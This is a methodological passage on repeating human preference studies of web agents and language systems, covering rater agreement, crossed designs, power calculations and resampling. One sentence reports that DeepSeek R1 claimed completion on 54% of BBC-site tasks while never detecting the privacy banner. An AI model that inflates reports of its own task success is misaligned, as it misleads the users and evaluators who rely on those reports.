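Anupam and colleagues repeated part of their web agent arena study with different people and different wording. They first recruited users through Prolific in five English-speaking countries. Each user wrote a task that required visiting websites, and two agents attempted it, using models picked at random from five released in 2025. The user read both logs, watched recordings of the browser, marked steps that had gone wrong and then voted for one agent or a tie. A typical session took about 35 minutes. The researchers kept 109 votes from 98 people.

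They then picked 25 of these tasks at random and showed the same logs and recordings to new Prolific participants, who could also choose either agent or a tie. The new raters gave 165 judgements and spent an average of 57 seconds on each.

| Comparison | Ties included | Ties removed |
|---|---|---|
| New raters' majority and the original user | 63.2% | 100% |
| One new rater and another | 57.6% | 83% |

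Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of tasks behind the 63.2%. With at most 25 tasks, the only result that rounds to 63.2% is 12 matches out of 19. The other six tasks may have been dropped because the new raters had no clear majority, but that is a guess. With 19 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 81%.

Anupam and colleagues conclude that the raters differed more in their "decision thresholds" than in how they ranked the agents. For example, two raters may both think agent B did slightly better than agent A but disagree about whether the gap is large enough to matter.

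The perfect match without ties only modestly supports this reading. The paper doesn't report how many tasks were left. If there were 12, unrelated verdicts would match on all of them only about once in 4,000 tries, so the two groups clearly shared some view of the agents. But a perfect match on 12 tasks is compatible with the majority contradicting the original user on up to 22% of tasks in the long run.

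Thresholds can't be the whole explanation. If they were, two people who each picked an agent would always pick the same one, but they did so only 83% of the time. Occasional slips could account for this. If each rater picks the generally preferred agent with probability 0.906, two raters match with probability 0.906² + 0.094² = 0.83, and a majority of five is almost never wrong. A few tasks on which people were really divided could also produce the same average. Results for each task would help to show which explanation is right.

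Removing ties also leaves out the closest cases, in which a rater who called a tie may have leaned towards the other agent. Researchers could test this by asking everyone who calls a tie which agent they would pick if they had to. If raters differ only in their threshold for calling a tie, most of those asked will side with the majority.

The lack of a "both bad" option may have added to the disagreement about ties, since raters who thought both agents had failed could either call a tie or pick the less bad attempt. The researchers did not count "both bad" votes because they wanted to measure partial progress in such cases.

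The new raters also knew less about the tasks. The original users had written the tasks themselves and gone through the logs step by step, while the new raters had to work out what a stranger wanted in about a minute. Both groups came from Prolific, so the comparison can't show whether experts or an agent's regular users would agree.

The re-rating also doesn't test the ranking of the five models. Five models form ten pairs, and each pair received about 11 of the original votes but only two or three from the re-rated tasks. DeepSeek R1 came first, although it was the only model that couldn't process screenshots. In a separate test of 80 tasks on the BBC's website, R1 never detected the privacy banner but reported 54% of tasks as complete, while no other model reported more than 24%. There is no evidence that such reports misled the voters, but they could mislead new raters in the same way.

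The paper also describes a sizeable gap between people and automated judges. But with ties included, GPT-4o matched the original users on 13 of the 19 tasks (68%), and the new human majority matched them on 12.

### Other repeats involving agents

No published study seems to have asked raters which of two agents behaved more sensibly and then deliberately varied the rater pool, the wording or the answer options. The nearest case besides *BrowserArena* is *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an arena for agents that operate a whole desktop computer. It collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents from members of the public and Prolific workers. About a third of the votes were ties, including "both bad".

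Three new annotators independently labelled a sample of 100 trajectories. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for preferences, 0.78 for correctness, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety. These figures cover only agreement among the three, so they don't show how often the three agreed with the original voters.

Wang and colleagues also shortened 100 pairs of trajectories, which could run to 50 steps, to their first 15 steps and had three annotators vote on them again. The agents' new scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the originals. The researchers attribute the difference to the missing steps, but the raters had also changed, and 100 pairs give only a rough ranking of 12 agents. If the same annotators had also judged the full versions of some pairs, the researchers could have separated these causes.

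The arena had two rater pools, but people wrote their own tasks, so the public and the Prolific workers judged different trajectories. In a result relevant to the flight example, agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none or many, but the tasks that prompted questions may also have differed from the rest.

In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), participants played with each agent three times and rated it after each round. Each participant's ratings were highly consistent, though participants may have remembered their earlier answers. This consistency does not show whether new people would agree.

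### Repeated evaluations of language systems

Researchers have repeated far more human evaluations of written text than of agents. In the ReproHum project, laboratories rerun published studies in which people judged the output of language systems. ReproNLP, a series of shared exercises, collects such results. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) describe the latest round in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. The round covers eight repeats of six experiments, and they expect it to be the last.

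| What raters judged | Original raters | Repeats | Pairs of systems in the original order | Variation in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 1.1% |
| Closeness of a paraphrase to the original | Unknown | 2 | 6 of 6 both times | 4.1% |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 25.9% |
| Whether rewriting kept the meaning | 6 | 1 | 6 of 15 | 29.9% |
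| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 2 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | 33.9% |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 58.7% |

The last column is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a system's scores across the original and its repeats, divided by their mean. It is corrected for small samples and averaged over systems. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10% good, up to about 30% medium, and anything higher poor. Of the 26 sets of evaluations they list from 2023 to 2025, eight fall below 10%, 13 between 10% and 30%, and five above 30%.

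Scores can change a lot while the order stays the same. In the readability study, new raters gave all three systems lower marks, such as 3.85 instead of 4.71 out of 5, but ranked them identically. In *ReproHum #0927-3*, new raters gave higher scores to every method for controlling a model's writing, including the baselines. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks, and the main conclusions held despite slight variation. In other cases, the order changed. The system that came first for keeping the meaning, with 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat with 46.

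The coefficient of variation depends on how researchers express the result. In the study of overall quality, raters ranked the better of two summaries first and the other second. One system's average rank was 1.38 in the original study and 1.27 and 1.49 in the repeats, which gives a coefficient of 35%. In the same data, the system came first 62%, 73% and 51% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 22%. A repeat of an agent study should report the difference in percentage points, with its margin of error, instead of this coefficient.

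Belz and colleagues find that studies with more raters and fewer answer options tended to repeat better. Seven of the nine sets with a variation below 11% offered three answers or fewer. Variation averaged 16% for comparisons between systems and 23% for direct ratings, but a few very poor results account for that gap, and the medians are about 20% and 18%. Variation ranged from 4% to 34% in six sets with a forced choice, and was 15% and 22% in the two that offered a tie. Nobody assigned these features at random, so one study may have repeated better than another because its question was easier.

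When a repeat contradicted the original, the organisers had language models answer the same questions. The models' answers matched the original order for the scientific definitions, and matched the original and one of the two repeats for overall quality. The organisers stress that this doesn't show the other repeat was badly run, since its raters may have been unusual. It is also doubtful that models can settle disagreements between rater pools, because the automated judges in Jha's comparison agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts.

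### Fixing the claim and the test of success

Before collecting new answers, researchers should write down which findings they expect to hold, in terms specific enough to be proven wrong. For example, they could predict that "among online workers, more than half of those who choose an agent choose B", whereas "people prefer B" is too vague to test.

Whether a replication succeeds depends on how success is defined as well as on the claim being tested. Anupam and colleagues' result would have failed a test that required the new majority to match the original answer, including ties, on at least 80% of tasks. It would have passed a test that only required the two to favour the same agent when neither was a tie, since they agreed on 100% of those tasks. Both tests are defensible, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the votes can report the verdict they prefer.

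If a study ranks agents, researchers should specify which changes in order would count as a failure. Two agents that were too close to separate in the original study may well swap places even when the study is repeated unchanged. A reversal between agents that were 20 points apart is much stronger evidence that something changed.

The written plan should also cover the exclusion rules, the treatment of ties and every detail of the form. ReproHum laboratories use a standard datasheet for this, and they don't discuss their repeats with one another, so that their results don't influence each other. The project at first tried to match every detail of the original studies but stopped, partly because a sound result should hold despite small differences. Researchers can accept such differences if they record them.

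### Separating the causes

The trajectories must be identical, so researchers should save the original recordings instead of running the agents again. They should also keep the surrounding comparisons the same, unlike in the navigation surveys. In the self-driving-car surveys, the rater pool and the wording changed together. Researchers can avoid this problem with a crossed design, which includes every combination of the features they want to test. In the flight example, each person would see one of four forms, assigned at random within their rater pool.

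| Question | A or B | A, B, tie or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaved more sensibly? | Form 1 | Form 2 |
| Which would you rather use? | Form 3 | Form 4 |

Giving all four forms to both online workers and travel agents produces eight groups. Comparing forms 1 and 2 with forms 3 and 4 shows the effect of the wording, and comparing forms 1 and 3 with forms 2 and 4 shows the effect of the options. Researchers assign the forms at random, but they can't assign people's occupations, so a difference between the two pools' ratings may come from expertise, age, income or anything else that distinguishes the pools.

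One group should repeat the study with the original form and the original pool. If support for B falls by eight points in that group, an eight-point fall among travel agents is no evidence that their profession matters.

To measure the effect of the options, researchers might compare B's share in the forced choice with its decisive share on the longer form.

A crossed design needs fewer people because each answer counts towards all three comparisons. With 776 people split into eight groups of 97, every comparison has 388 people on each side. Testing the three changes one at a time against a shared original form would take four groups of about 388, or roughly 1,550 people.

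It can also show that a change affects one pool more than the other. Suppose the new wording lowers B's support from 60% to 50% among online workers but leaves it at 55% among travel agents. The average effect, a drop of five points, describes neither pool. Researchers who want to measure the difference between the two effects as precisely as the average effect need to plan for four times as many answers.

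### How many answers to collect

The usual formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of independent answers needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 60% from 50% takes n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 385 people in each group. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560. If the researchers compare shares of decisive answers and 30% of people choose "tie" or "neither", they need 550 people in each group to get 385 decisive answers.

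Ten answers from one rater give less information than one answer each from ten raters, because someone who likes cautious agents will tend to favour them every time. If each rater gives m answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is r, the study needs about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many answers as it would with one answer per rater. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 730 answers from 74 raters. With a correlation of 0.3, each group needs about 1,425 answers from 143 raters.

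Extra raters can't make up for a shortage of tasks. If the effect of a new wording varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over ten tasks is uncertain by about nine points in either direction, however many people rate each task. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty falls to about three points. A study of the flight booking alone can show what people think of that booking, but not whether people generally prefer agents that ask.

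Published power calculations are worth checking. Wang and colleagues write that more than 200 votes per pair of agents give at least a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 50 Elo points, which means the stronger agent wins 57% of the time. By the standard formula, 200 direct votes give only about a 50% chance of detecting that gap, and a 90% chance requires more than 500. Their 2,201 votes cover 12 agents, or 66 pairs, so each pair has about 33 votes on average. Votes on other pairs add some indirect information, but agents ranked close together may still swap places if the study is repeated.

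### Resampling raters and tasks

Bootstrapping estimates a margin of error by drawing many new samples from the data and recalculating the result each time. Wang and colleagues resampled individual votes, which treats each vote as independent. But 237 members of the public cast roughly 1,500 of the votes, about six each, so a few people with unusual tastes could affect the ranking more than the published margins of error reflect.

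When several raters judge the same tasks, researchers should resample both:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do this separately within each group.
2. Draw the tasks in the same way, using the same draw for every group.
3. Count each answer once for every time its rater and its task appear together. An answer from a rater drawn twice, on a task drawn three times, counts six times.
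4. Recalculate the result, and repeat the procedure several thousand times.

The interval is the middle 95% of these results. It tends to be slightly too wide, which is a smaller problem than ignoring the tasks altogether. No resampling method works well with only four or five tasks, because so few tasks give too little information about how others would turn out.

### Deciding whether the result held

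Suppose that 60 of 100 raters choose B in the first study and 58 of 100 in the repeat. Under the normal approximation, the first result differs significantly from an even split (p = 0.046) and the second does not (p = 0.11). But the two results differ by only two percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so this is not a failed replication.

Small studies often miss real effects, so it is easy to mistake a repeat without a significant result for evidence against the first study. If 60% of the whole pool prefers B, a repeat with 100 raters has only about an even chance of producing a significant result. Even a repeat in which 50 of 100 raters choose B would not clearly contradict the first study, because the ten-point difference is within the margin of error.

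Researchers should therefore test the difference between the two studies directly. But finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the result held, because a repeat with 20 raters would rarely find one even if the result had changed. They should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example ten points, and then compare that threshold with the 95% interval for the change.

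| Interval for the change in B's share | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −4 to +6 points | The result held to within ten points. |
| −25 to −12 points | Support for B fell by more than ten points. |
| −14 to +8 points | The repeat is inconclusive. |

Showing that B's share changed by less than ten points between two studies requires a large sample in both. If B's true share is 60% both times, each study needs about 500 independent answers to have an 80% chance of showing this. If the original study had only 100 raters, no repeat can reach that chance, however large it is, because the original's margin of error alone is about ten points. The researchers would then do better to run the original and altered forms side by side, with new raters for both.
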